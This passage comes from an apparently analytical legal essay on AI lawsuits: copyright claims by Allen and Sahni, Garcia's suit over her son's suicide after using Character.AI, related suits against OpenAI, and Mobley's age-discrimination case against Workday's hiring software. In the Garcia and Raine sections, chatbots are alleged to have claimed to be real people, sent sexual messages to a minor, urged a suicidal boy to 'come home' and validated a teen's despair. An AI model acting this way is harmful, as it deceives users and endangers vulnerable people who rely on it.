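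The owl example is persuasive about a three-word prompt, but less so about someone who keeps prompting until the picture matches what he had in mind, because a photographer who takes 2,500 shots and prints one is also choosing among results he only partly controlled. The government replies that photographers usually control the pose, lighting or background as well, and that nothing in the record suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one.

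Allen has made that reply harder to answer. He would not show the Office his prompts, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick. The judge can consider only what the Office had, so nobody in the case can compare the prompts with the picture. As with Thaler, what Allen told the Office at the start may determine how useful the ruling is to others. The ruling may also become outdated quickly. The government says the case doesn't concern newer AI models, which let users revise an image step by step in plain English.

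Both sides in Allen's case can use Thaler's. The government cites Millett's holding that authors must be human, which doesn't settle whether Allen was the author. Allen can cite Millett's comment that the author need only be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Patently-O's *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case* (2026) notes that the Justice Department quoted this comment to the Supreme Court, although the comment could cover more AI users than the Copyright Office has accepted as authors. The comment is probably dictum, and neither it nor the holding binds a judge in Colorado.

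By January 2026, both sides had asked for summary judgment. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as still pending on May 28, and there is no sign of a ruling since.

Ankit Sahni filed a suit that month. He had photographed a sunset and used an AI program to redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, and the Office refused to register the result. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), a post on the law firm blog IP & Media Law Updates, argues that Sahni's claim may be stronger than Allen's because he started from his own photograph, which is visible in the final picture. But a win for either man might only make the Office reconsider his application.

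### What the clean loss was worth

The best defense of Thaler's strategy is that it produced a clear answer with little burden on anyone else. His lawyers worked for free, and nobody now has to spend years finding out whether an American court will accept a machine as an author. Millett's holding was also narrow, which is what Alicia Solow-Niederman wanted from the first judges to face a new question.

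The answer is less useful than it looks, because few people want to name a machine as the author. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on a legal blog, welcomed the ruling but expected it to have little practical effect. The Copyright Office had required a human author since 1973, so Thaler's effort of almost seven years confirmed an existing rule. No court has yet ruled on the question that affects the baker.

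Frederick Schauer's concern about untypical cases applies here, though so far the harm seems small. Thaler's side warned that his loss could endanger other creators who rely on technology, according to PetaPixel's *Department of Justice Urges Supreme Court Not to Hear AI Image Authorship* (2026). But the Copyright Office published its strict guidance on AI in March 2023, before any court had ruled on his picture, and by January 2026 it had registered thousands of works made using AI. In Mondaq's *Dr. Thaler Is Right in Part*, lawyers argue that he deserved to lose and that the Office has since taken the human authorship rule too far. If they are right, the problem for ordinary users comes mainly from the Office, not from Thaler's loss.

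An unusual case can also help ordinary people if its facts are good. In Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (1884), the Supreme Court held that copyright could protect a photograph. The photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had posed Oscar Wilde and arranged the costume, drapery and light, so the judges could see what he had contributed. Few photographers take that much trouble, yet courts went on to protect most ordinary snapshots. An AI user who had kept every prompt and sketch might have set a similar precedent for people like the baker, but Thaler's picture came with no human contribution for a judge to build on.

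Abbott's point about openness is the strongest part of the project's case, and the loss left it unresolved. An applicant who admits to using Midjourney may have to give up part of the claim, while one who doesn't mention it may get a certificate for the whole picture, as Kashtanova at first did. A court can cancel a registration if the owner knowingly left out material that someone else made, but somebody has to discover the omission first, and most pictures don't get the national news coverage that might expose it.

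## Garcia v. Character Technologies: a mother's suit over a chatbot

Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer who was neither rich nor famous, sued the makers of the chatbot app Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Like Stephen Thaler, she worked with lawyers who wanted to test a legal theory, but she was also suing over her son's death. In May 2025 she won one of the first American rulings on whether companies may be liable for harm that a chatbot's conversations cause a user.

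### Ten months on the app

Judge Anne Conway summarized Garcia's allegations in an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025). She had to assume the allegations were true because the companies had moved to dismiss the case. The case ended before anyone tested them at trial.

Users of Character.AI chat with "Characters", which play fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. Before a reply appears, the user sees typing dots like those in a phone's messaging app. Characters stammer, write "Uhm" and often insist that they are real people. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

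Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and mostly talked to Characters based on the television series Game of Thrones. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the Characters. He became withdrawn, quit the school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and died shortly after a last exchange with the Character, which had urged him to "come home" to it.

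### Is an app a product?

Garcia's main theory was strict product liability, which makes the seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes even if the seller was careful. OpenAI defeated the radio host Mark Walters that same month partly because he could not show that it had been careless, and that defense would be less useful under strict liability. But strict liability applies only to products, and the companies said Character.AI was a service.

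Florida courts follow a legal guide that gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the word. Judges had generally refused to treat ideas as products. When families blamed a video game or Dungeons & Dragons books for a death or an attack, courts held that the stories in them were not products. Conway preferred a Florida trial court's reasoning in a case about Lyft, the ride-hailing company. A person hit by a Lyft driver had argued that the app distracted drivers, and the judge treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned how it worked rather than any idea it expressed.

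Conway divided Garcia's complaints in the same way. The app counted as a product for complaints about its design, which were that it did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or block indecent content, and had Characters imitate human mannerisms. It did not count as a product for claims that arose from "ideas or expressions" within it, such as the sexual messages and the remarks about suicide. The mannerisms are hard to classify as design or content, because a Character that writes "Uhm" is producing words.

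Most of the other claims did not depend on whether the app was a product. The failure-to-warn claim partly did, because such a claim can rest on strict liability as well as negligence.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Continues | The companies allegedly released an app with foreseeable risks that they could control |
| Negligence based on breaking a child protection law | Continues | Neither side properly explained whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity |
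| Failure to warn | Continues | Garcia says she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Deceptive trade practices | Continues | Characters allegedly insisted they were real people, and Sewell believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Continues | The companies allegedly profited from Sewell's subscription and personal data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | Nobody touched Sewell, and the conduct was not aimed at his mother |

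The negligence ruling may be the most useful to other families. Florida law normally holds someone responsible for another person's suicide only if they had custody of that person, as a hospital does. Conway rejected Garcia's argument that control over an app was similar to custody. She relied instead on a general Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others has to take precautions against it.

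### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The companies' broadest defense was that the First Amendment barred the whole suit, because users have a right to receive what the Characters write. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma had barred from buying its beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the companies had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining what made them alike. She cited an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a company that leaves decisions about hateful posts to an AI has made any expressive choice. Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output.

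Eric Goldman, the law professor who had called the Walters suit a waste of time, was scathing in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He wrote that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the real uncertainty is over who the speaker is. He thought the companies had weakened their case by relying on the rights of readers instead of their own right to publish. The free speech group FIRE argued in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects that if courts protect chatbot output, most injury claims will fail unless the plaintiff can meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

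Goldman seems right that a chatbot's words are speech. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a diagnosis or a ballot measure has an interest in reading the answer. If the answer were not speech, a government could easily censor it, harming many people who never sue anyone. But Garcia could have conceded this and still had a case. The First Amendment doesn't protect a business that falsely tells customers its therapist is licensed, and a warning to parents wouldn't change what the chatbot says. The earlier cases also involved films and games that were the same for everyone, while the Characters were replying to one boy who had said he was a minor.

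Goldman also called the line between design and content "nonsensical", because nobody can describe a defect in a chat app without discussing what it writes. He added that an app can't be defective for failing to check ages when the Constitution stops the government from requiring such checks. That second objection became somewhat weaker a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. In August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block a California law on algorithmic feeds for children. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that predictive algorithms are not protected speech. That supports treating some design features separately from content, but those algorithms choose which posts to show a child, while a chatbot writes the messages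 itself.

### Google and the two founders

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a conversational AI at Google. The company refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left and founded Character Technologies. Google later supplied the startup's computing power, and in August 2024 it paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license the startup's technology and rehire both men.

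Conway let Garcia pursue two claims against Google. Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component if it had supplied the underlying model and helped to build it into the app. It could also be liable for aiding Character Technologies if it knew that the app was dangerous, and warnings from its own researchers made that knowledge plausible.

Goldman feared that any company could now be liable for what others build on its AI model. Big companies might then keep their models to themselves, which would hurt small developers. Conway's reasoning was narrower. She wrote that it would not be enough for Character Technologies to have merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged much closer involvement by Google. The ruling therefore gives a company more reason to worry about a custom partnership than about publishing a model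 for anyone to use.

The court had not finally decided whether the founders could be sued in Florida. They did not live there, and Garcia conceded that the state's ordinary jurisdiction rules did not reach them. She argued instead that the company was merely their instrument. Conway gave her time to look for evidence and let the founders raise their objection again in 90 days. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) correctly reported that the claims against both men were going forward, but that ruling was provisional.

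### What an early win is worth

Conway only assumed that Garcia's account was true, so her ruling can't help a later family prove that a chatbot was defective or that it caused a death. The ruling can help the family reach discovery, when they may see internal documents for the first time. The prospect of discovery also makes a settlement more likely.

Conway's decision doesn't bind any other judge, but lawyers can cite it, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, presents it as extending the reasoning of the social media addiction cases to chatbots. The product ruling is easy to overstate. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (McLaughlin, 2023), a California judge's tentative ruling also let a product claim over the Uber app continue, because the plaintiffs had alleged that the app was a product. The judge left them to produce evidence for this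 later.

Defendants usually can't appeal a ruling like Conway's until the case is over, unless the judge agrees. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged her to send the speech question to the appeals court immediately. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) reports that she refused in July 2025. An appeal could have produced a rule that bound every federal trial court in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and it could also have ended Garcia's case.

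### Lawyers who come back

Garcia's lawyers had a longer-term interest in the law than she did. One was Meetali Jain, who founded the Tech Justice Law Project, a group that brings lawsuits partly to change how the law treats technology. Another was the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that has represented families in suits against social media companies since 2021. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), the firm aims to use product liability to force companies to design safer products. The firm used that theory in Garcia's case. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against manipulative design, supported the suit.

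An invented example shows what such groups add. Suppose a lawyer who takes a third of any winnings has a case with a 20% chance of winning $5 million. The expected fee is 0.2 × $5 million ÷ 3, or about $333,000. Expert evidence on how the chatbot works costs $1 million, and evidence about the particular family costs $100,000. The lawyer should turn the case down, because the expected loss is about $767,000. A firm with ten such cases can use the same evidence about the chatbot in all of them. Its expected fees rise to $3.33 million and its costs only to $2 million, so it can afford to represent people it would have refused one at a time.

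The arithmetic works only for severe injuries, because the fees from ten claims of $20,000 would not cover the experts.

Handling many similar cases makes the groups something like repeat players. They choose which cases to file, reuse arguments and know the other side's lawyers. But the client decides whether to settle, and a lawyer is not allowed to refuse a good offer to get a precedent. A company can avoid a ruling by offering the client enough money, so Garcia's lawyers had much more control over how the litigation started than over how it ended.

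### The settlement

In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that the agreement came with settlements in four other cases. These included suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the filings did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case.

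The settlement left undecided whether the app was legally a product, whether its output was protected speech, whether it had caused Sewell's death, and how much Google had to do with it. As Galanter would predict, the companies avoided a ruling on facts very sympathetic to the plaintiff. But the settlement did not erase the earlier ruling against them, which lawyers were still citing in April.

Character Technologies and the Social Media Victims Law Center also issued a joint statement that praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. If a later family sues with other lawyers, the company may quote that statement against them. In late 2025, before the settlement, the company had already stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its Characters. That protected children whose parents had never heard of Garcia, but it also took the app away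 from teenagers who had enjoyed it harmlessly.

### Adam Raine and the cases that followed

Similar suits against OpenAI, a much larger company, soon followed Garcia's. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They said ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, validated his worst thoughts and drawn him away from his family. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California in November. The Raines' law firm, Edelson (2026), advertises that it was building cases against AI companies before the field became crowded.

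In January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of 13 of these suits despite an objection from one plaintiffs' lawyer, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own claim. One judge handles the shared questions, including discovery, so families don't have to fight separately for the same documents. But one bad ruling on a shared question can hurt all of them.

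The new plaintiffs are less like Sewell than the publicity suggests. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that discussed eight of the cases. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, only two of whom were minors. Frederick Schauer would have worried about this age difference, because a rule written with a 14-year-old in mind may not suit an adult who wants to talk frankly about despair without the chatbot refusing.

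Other suits raise questions that Conway never faced:

- In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide proceed alongside a similar one in state court, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported.
- A California judge ordered OpenAI that month to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).
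- A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported the company's reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn.

Neither the coordination order nor the two April orders decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it had caused anyone's death. The Florida State case could test Conway's reasoning most directly, because it is also in a Florida federal court. In October, the widow was still arguing that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

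State governments have since filed their own suits. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe. These suits could help people who can't afford a lawyer or whose injuries are too small to justify hiring one. They also rely largely on what the company told the public, so the dispute over chatbot speech matters less.

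### What caused a death

The companies' other main objection is that suicide has many causes. OpenAI cites Adam Raine's earlier problems and says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines and trusted people. In Sewell's case, a defense lawyer could have cited his diagnosis, the therapist's view that social media was to blame, and the ambiguity of "come home".

Statistics alone would rarely satisfy a court, because a plaintiff normally has to show that the chatbot more likely than not made the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 of a chatbot's teenage users would have died by suicide in a year without it, and that using it raised the number by 10%, to 550. The 50 additional deaths would be a terrible harm, but the chance that the chatbot made the difference in any one family's case would be only 50 in 550, or about 9%.

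Families answer that the law requires only a substantial cause, not a single one, and that they have better evidence than averages. The chat logs show what the chatbot wrote to one person and how that person responded. OpenAI's 100 referrals can also support the families, since they suggest that its system detected danger many times and let the conversation continue. This evidence seems a good reason to let such cases go to trial, but each family will still have to pay for its own experts, even if the cases are coordinated.

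### Laws on companion chatbots

Garcia also asked legislators for rules that would not depend on a verdict. She told a Senate committee that chatbots' memory captures a psychiatric profile of children (Garcia, 2025), and she supported California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. Legislators had introduced the bill before Conway ruled, so Conway's order can't have prompted it, though Garcia's suit had drawn attention to the problem.

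SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referrals to crisis services. For users they know to be minors, operators must give a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

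Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, without having to prove that the chatbot is a product. The right to recover legal fees makes modest claims more attractive to lawyers, which Conway's ruling could not do. A New York law has similar requirements, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

California's protections for minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age. Sewell had identified himself as a minor, so his family could have argued that the company knew. But a child who lies about his age, or is never asked, may get only the protections that adults have.

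## Mobley v. Workday: one job applicant and automated hiring

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday for discrimination. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday to collect and screen applications, and every one had turned him down. More than 15,000 people have since joined the age discrimination part of his case, though no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

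### A hundred rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and has worked in finance, computer support and customer service. His résumé listed Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his graduation year, 1995, from which software could infer his race and age. Some employers also made him take personality tests, on which he says people with depression tend to do worse. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

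He relied mainly on three federal laws. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers disability. All three forbid intentional discrimination, as well as some practices that look neutral but screen out many more people from a protected group. Lawyers call this second kind of discrimination disparate impact, and a plaintiff can prove it without showing that anyone meant to discriminate.

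Employers are already responsible for the screening methods they use. Mobley argued that the company supplying the software is responsible too, and he sued only Workday. If he could have sued only employers, he would have needed a separate case against each one, usually over a single job.

### Workday as the employers' agent

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it gave too little detail, but she let him amend it. She ruled on the amended complaint in July, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

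| Theory | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday is the employers' agent | Continues | Employers allegedly gave it the task of rejecting applicants |
| Workday is an employment agency | Dismissed | Agencies find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself |
| Workday is an indirect employer | Not decided | The agent theory was enough |
| Workday discriminated on purpose | Dismissed, unless discovery produces evidence | Knowing that a tool has a biased effect is not the same as intending it |
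| Workday helped employers break California law | Dismissed, with permission to try again | Mobley named no employer that had discriminated |

The three federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts in other regions had held that an outside company becomes an agent when an employer gives it work that employers traditionally do, such as hiring or running a pension plan. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés in an office.

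Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without agent liability, nobody would be liable for it. The gap is somewhat narrower than her example suggests, because applicants could still sue the employers for disparate impact, but they would first have to discover the filter.

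Lin also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. This protects makers of ordinary office software. It also gives hiring software companies a reason to make employers choose every criterion themselves, which might not help applicants. A recruiter's crude rule against anyone with more than 20 years' experience could exclude more older people than a software-generated score would.

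The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Lin, has held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII and the ADEA. It has not decided whether an outside company can be liable as an employer's agent. For now the agent rule is one trial judge's reading of the statutes, though it rests on their wording and on several appeals court decisions.

### What Mobley had that other plaintiffs lack

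Congress wrote these statutes for workers whose losses are often too small to pay for a lawsuit. An employer that loses normally has to pay the worker's lawyers, while a worker who sues in good faith and loses rarely has to pay the employer's. Suppose a rejected applicant lost $20,000 in wages and has a 30% chance of winning a case that would take a lawyer 500 hours. A lawyer working for a third of the winnings could expect 0.3 × $6,667, or about $2,000. If the court instead awards fees at $400 an hour, the expected payment is 0.3 × $200,000 = $60,000, or $120 an hour. That is still too low for many lawyers, but it doubles if the chance of winning is 60%. The care worker who lost a job to a chatbot's false accusation is not covered by a similar rule, because libel plaintiffs usually pay their own lawyers even when they win.

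The fee rule matters more in Mobley's case because people who prove only disparate impact under Title VII or the ADA can recover lost pay, but not punitive damages or damages for distress.

In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the three statutes, asked to file a brief supporting Mobley. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin accepted the brief because the case raised questions no court had decided. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the agency had argued for the agent theory Lin later adopted.

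A later plaintiff may not get that help. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that the EEOC guidance cited in the brief was later deleted, and that President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement. The order applies to federal agencies and doesn't stop private people from suing, so suits like Mobley's are now the main way to enforce disparate impact law.

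Mobley's last advantage was that he could begin his suit without seeing the software. He used his own rejections, the times they arrived, and Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates. Anyone who saves old emails could gather similar evidence. Lin compared his 100 rejections to 100 qualified applicants like him all failing at one employer. The comparison was generous, because 100 people of the same race, age and disability would have different résumés, whereas Mobley sent his own each time, and a weakness in that résumé could have produced the same result. But at that stage he only had to make discrimination plausible. Someone with a single rejection probably could not have done so, and Lin treated Mobley's case as different from an earlier suit in which a worker had asked the judge to infer a pattern from his own firing.

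### Fifteen thousand people join

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim in a collective action, a procedure the ADEA borrows from federal wage law. A collective action resembles a class action, but people have to opt in (Holland & Knight, 2025). Mobley's lawyers are now also seeking a class action, with claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

| | Collective action | Class action |
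|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | People who sign up | Usually everyone who fits the definition and doesn't opt out |
| Effect on people who do nothing | They keep their own claims, but the time limit for suing may pass | The result usually binds them |
| What the lawyers must show | Members are alike in a way that matters to the claim | A stricter test, including shared questions and suitable representatives |
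| Position in late 2026 | Preliminary approval, which Workday wants withdrawn | Plaintiffs have applied, and Workday objects |

Judges consider a collective action twice. They first look mainly at the complaint and a few sworn statements, and approval at this step only allows the lawyers to send notices. Then, after discovery, they look at the evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, pointed out that judges "almost routinely" give the first approval, so the May 2025 order is little indication of whether Workday will lose.

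The more important part of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) concerned what the members have in common. Workday argued that applicants differed too much in their qualifications, the number of jobs they had sought and how often they had been rejected. Lin answered that the main question, whether the software puts people over 40 at a disadvantage, was the same for all of them. Applicants can ask a court to stop an unfair hiring process without proving that they would have been hired, though they may have to prove more to collect damages.

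Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, so the notices could reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that a company accused of discriminating widely can't use the number of people affected as a reason not to tell them. That July she extended the collective to applicants screened by HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024.

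Joining the collective is hard partly because applicants don't know whether they qualify. It covers only people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, and only if the employer saw the result or the system rejected them automatically. In August 2025 Lin said the notice should warn those who signed up that the employers they had applied to would learn their names, which might deter anyone still hoping to work there. Even if only one million people qualified, the 15,000 who joined would be 1.5% of them. In the Bartz settlement, where authors belonged to the class automatically, owners claimed payment for more than 90% of the books.

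### The rulings of 2026

In January 2026 Lin criticized Mobley's lawyers for slow work on discovery. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026), she wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. The lawyers disputed this. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reported that they were in talks with other firms and with the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of the advocacy group for older Americans. Under the fee rule, lawyers get paid only at the end and only if they win, so a small team has to finance years of work against a company with a large law firm.

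The AARP Foundation filed a brief in February on whether the ADEA allows disparate impact claims by job applicants or only by employees. Lin ruled in March that applicants can bring them, according to HR Dive. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order had changed little, and Lin had already taken the same position in a 2024 footnote. But the appeals courts that cover Illinois and Florida, among other states, have held that applicants cannot bring these claims. An older applicant in Chicago or Miami would therefore lose this claim in a local federal court, yet could join Mobley's collective in California. If the Ninth Circuit eventually sides with those courts, all 15,000 people in the collective will lose the claim.

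In June Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, which Mobley had been unable to use in 2024. He had since added three plaintiffs and a claim of sex discrimination. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the new complaint alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin held that the state's law therefore applies even to applicants who live elsewhere, and that Workday is responsible for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable. The ruling could help people across the country who were screened by a California company. It has firmer legal support than the federal agent ruling, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an employer's agent can be directly liable under the state law.

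The judge struck out FaithLinh Rowe's claim that the software discriminates against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. She had not authorized either addition. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the ADEA question to the Ninth Circuit early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### Proving how the software ranked people

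Mobley now has to prove what he only had to allege in 2024. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from people under 40 and 1,000 from older people, and the software rates 300 of the younger group "strong" or "good" but only 200 of the older group. A gap that large would almost certainly not be due to chance. To find it, an expert needs each applicant's score and age. Workday could then defend the gap by showing that the software relied on a reasonable factor other than age, such as recent experience with a particular program. Title VII has a stricter test for race, requiring a practice to be job-related and necessary for the business. The age claim, which 15,000 people have joined, is therefore the easiest for Workday to defend against.

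Cen and colleagues cite this case as one where such evidence is hard to get. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on two important requests, which Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

The plaintiffs wanted the data from Workday's bias tests. Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected it, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had published a fact sheet saying it tests for bias, but she did not think this waived the privilege. Maatman and his colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise other companies to put their own bias testing under lawyers' direction. The ruling came in a case brought for job applicants, but it may make it harder for later applicants to see such tests. A company can now advertise its testing and keep the results secret,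 though the best argument for the ruling is that a company might not test at all if it had to give the results to people suing it.

The plaintiffs also asked for data on applicants. Beeler ruled that the data belonged to Workday's customers and that Workday could not demand it from them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler urged everyone to cooperate, and she ordered Workday to hand over reports on the makeup of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools. Those reports may help with race and sex, but the standard federal form doesn't record age.

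### Do employers make the decisions?

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse the class action and break up the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. More than 11,500 organizations use its software, and each chooses whether to turn on the AI features and how to set them up. Workday says that because recruiters decide whom to reject, a court could judge its role only one job at a time.

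The argument does little to show that the software has no influence. A recruiter with 400 applications might read only the 40 with the best scores. The recruiter would formally reject the other 360, but the software would have determined that nobody read them. Workday also told the court in 2025 that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out, but Lin pointed to a Workday web page that promoted its "job recommendations".

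The argument is stronger as a reason not to try all the claims together. Another recruiter might read all 400 applications and ignore the scores, in which case Workday would not have hurt those applicants' chances. The challenged features also differ. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight rates how well an application fits, and Fetch finds past applicants for new openings. Workday says that two companies built them using different data. Lin could consider each feature separately, which would be less drastic than ending the collective.

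Workday also claims that there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they had obtained didn't include it, and would not give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin has not ruled on these claims. If they are accurate, the plaintiffs lack evidence of a disparity and its cause, two of the three things they have to prove.

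Workday's final comparison should be read with more caution. In sworn statements, the plaintiffs described rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that got Mobley past the motion to dismiss, since employers may have rejected him just as often without AI. But most applications fail at any employer, so the comparison can't reveal a smaller effect. If the software cut an older person's chance of an interview from 6% to 4%, nearly all applicants to both groups of employers would still report rejection or silence.

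Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. While the collective lasts, Workday can't end the case by paying Mobley alone, because each person who joined has their own claim. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members will have to sue one by one, and each will need the scores and ages, and an expert to interpret them.

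## What court records show about richer and poorer litigants

Some early AI plaintiffs, such as Derek Mobley and Megan Garcia, were little known before they sued, while others, such as Thomson Reuters and the New York Times, could pay for years of litigation. A few prominent suits can't show which kind of plaintiff is more common or how often each kind wins. Researchers have tried to find out by counting court decisions, some dating back to 1870.

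### Who sues over AI

The broadest count of AI disputes comes from Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026), in *Visible to the Court*. They searched a federal archive for court opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages and kept 559, dated from 2006 to April 2026, in which AI mattered to the dispute. In 217 of them, AI was only a tool in court work, usually because someone had filed a document written with it. The table covers the other 342.

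| Type of party | Plaintiffs | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, including class actions | 150 | 43 |
| Companies | 138 | 265 |
| Investors and shareholders | 23 | 2 |
| Government bodies | 21 | 24 |
| Others, such as universities and nonprofits | 10 | 8 |

Individuals were the largest group of plaintiffs in the 150 AI cases, which suggests that these lawsuits don't come mainly from rich companies. Thirty-seven of the cases were class actions.

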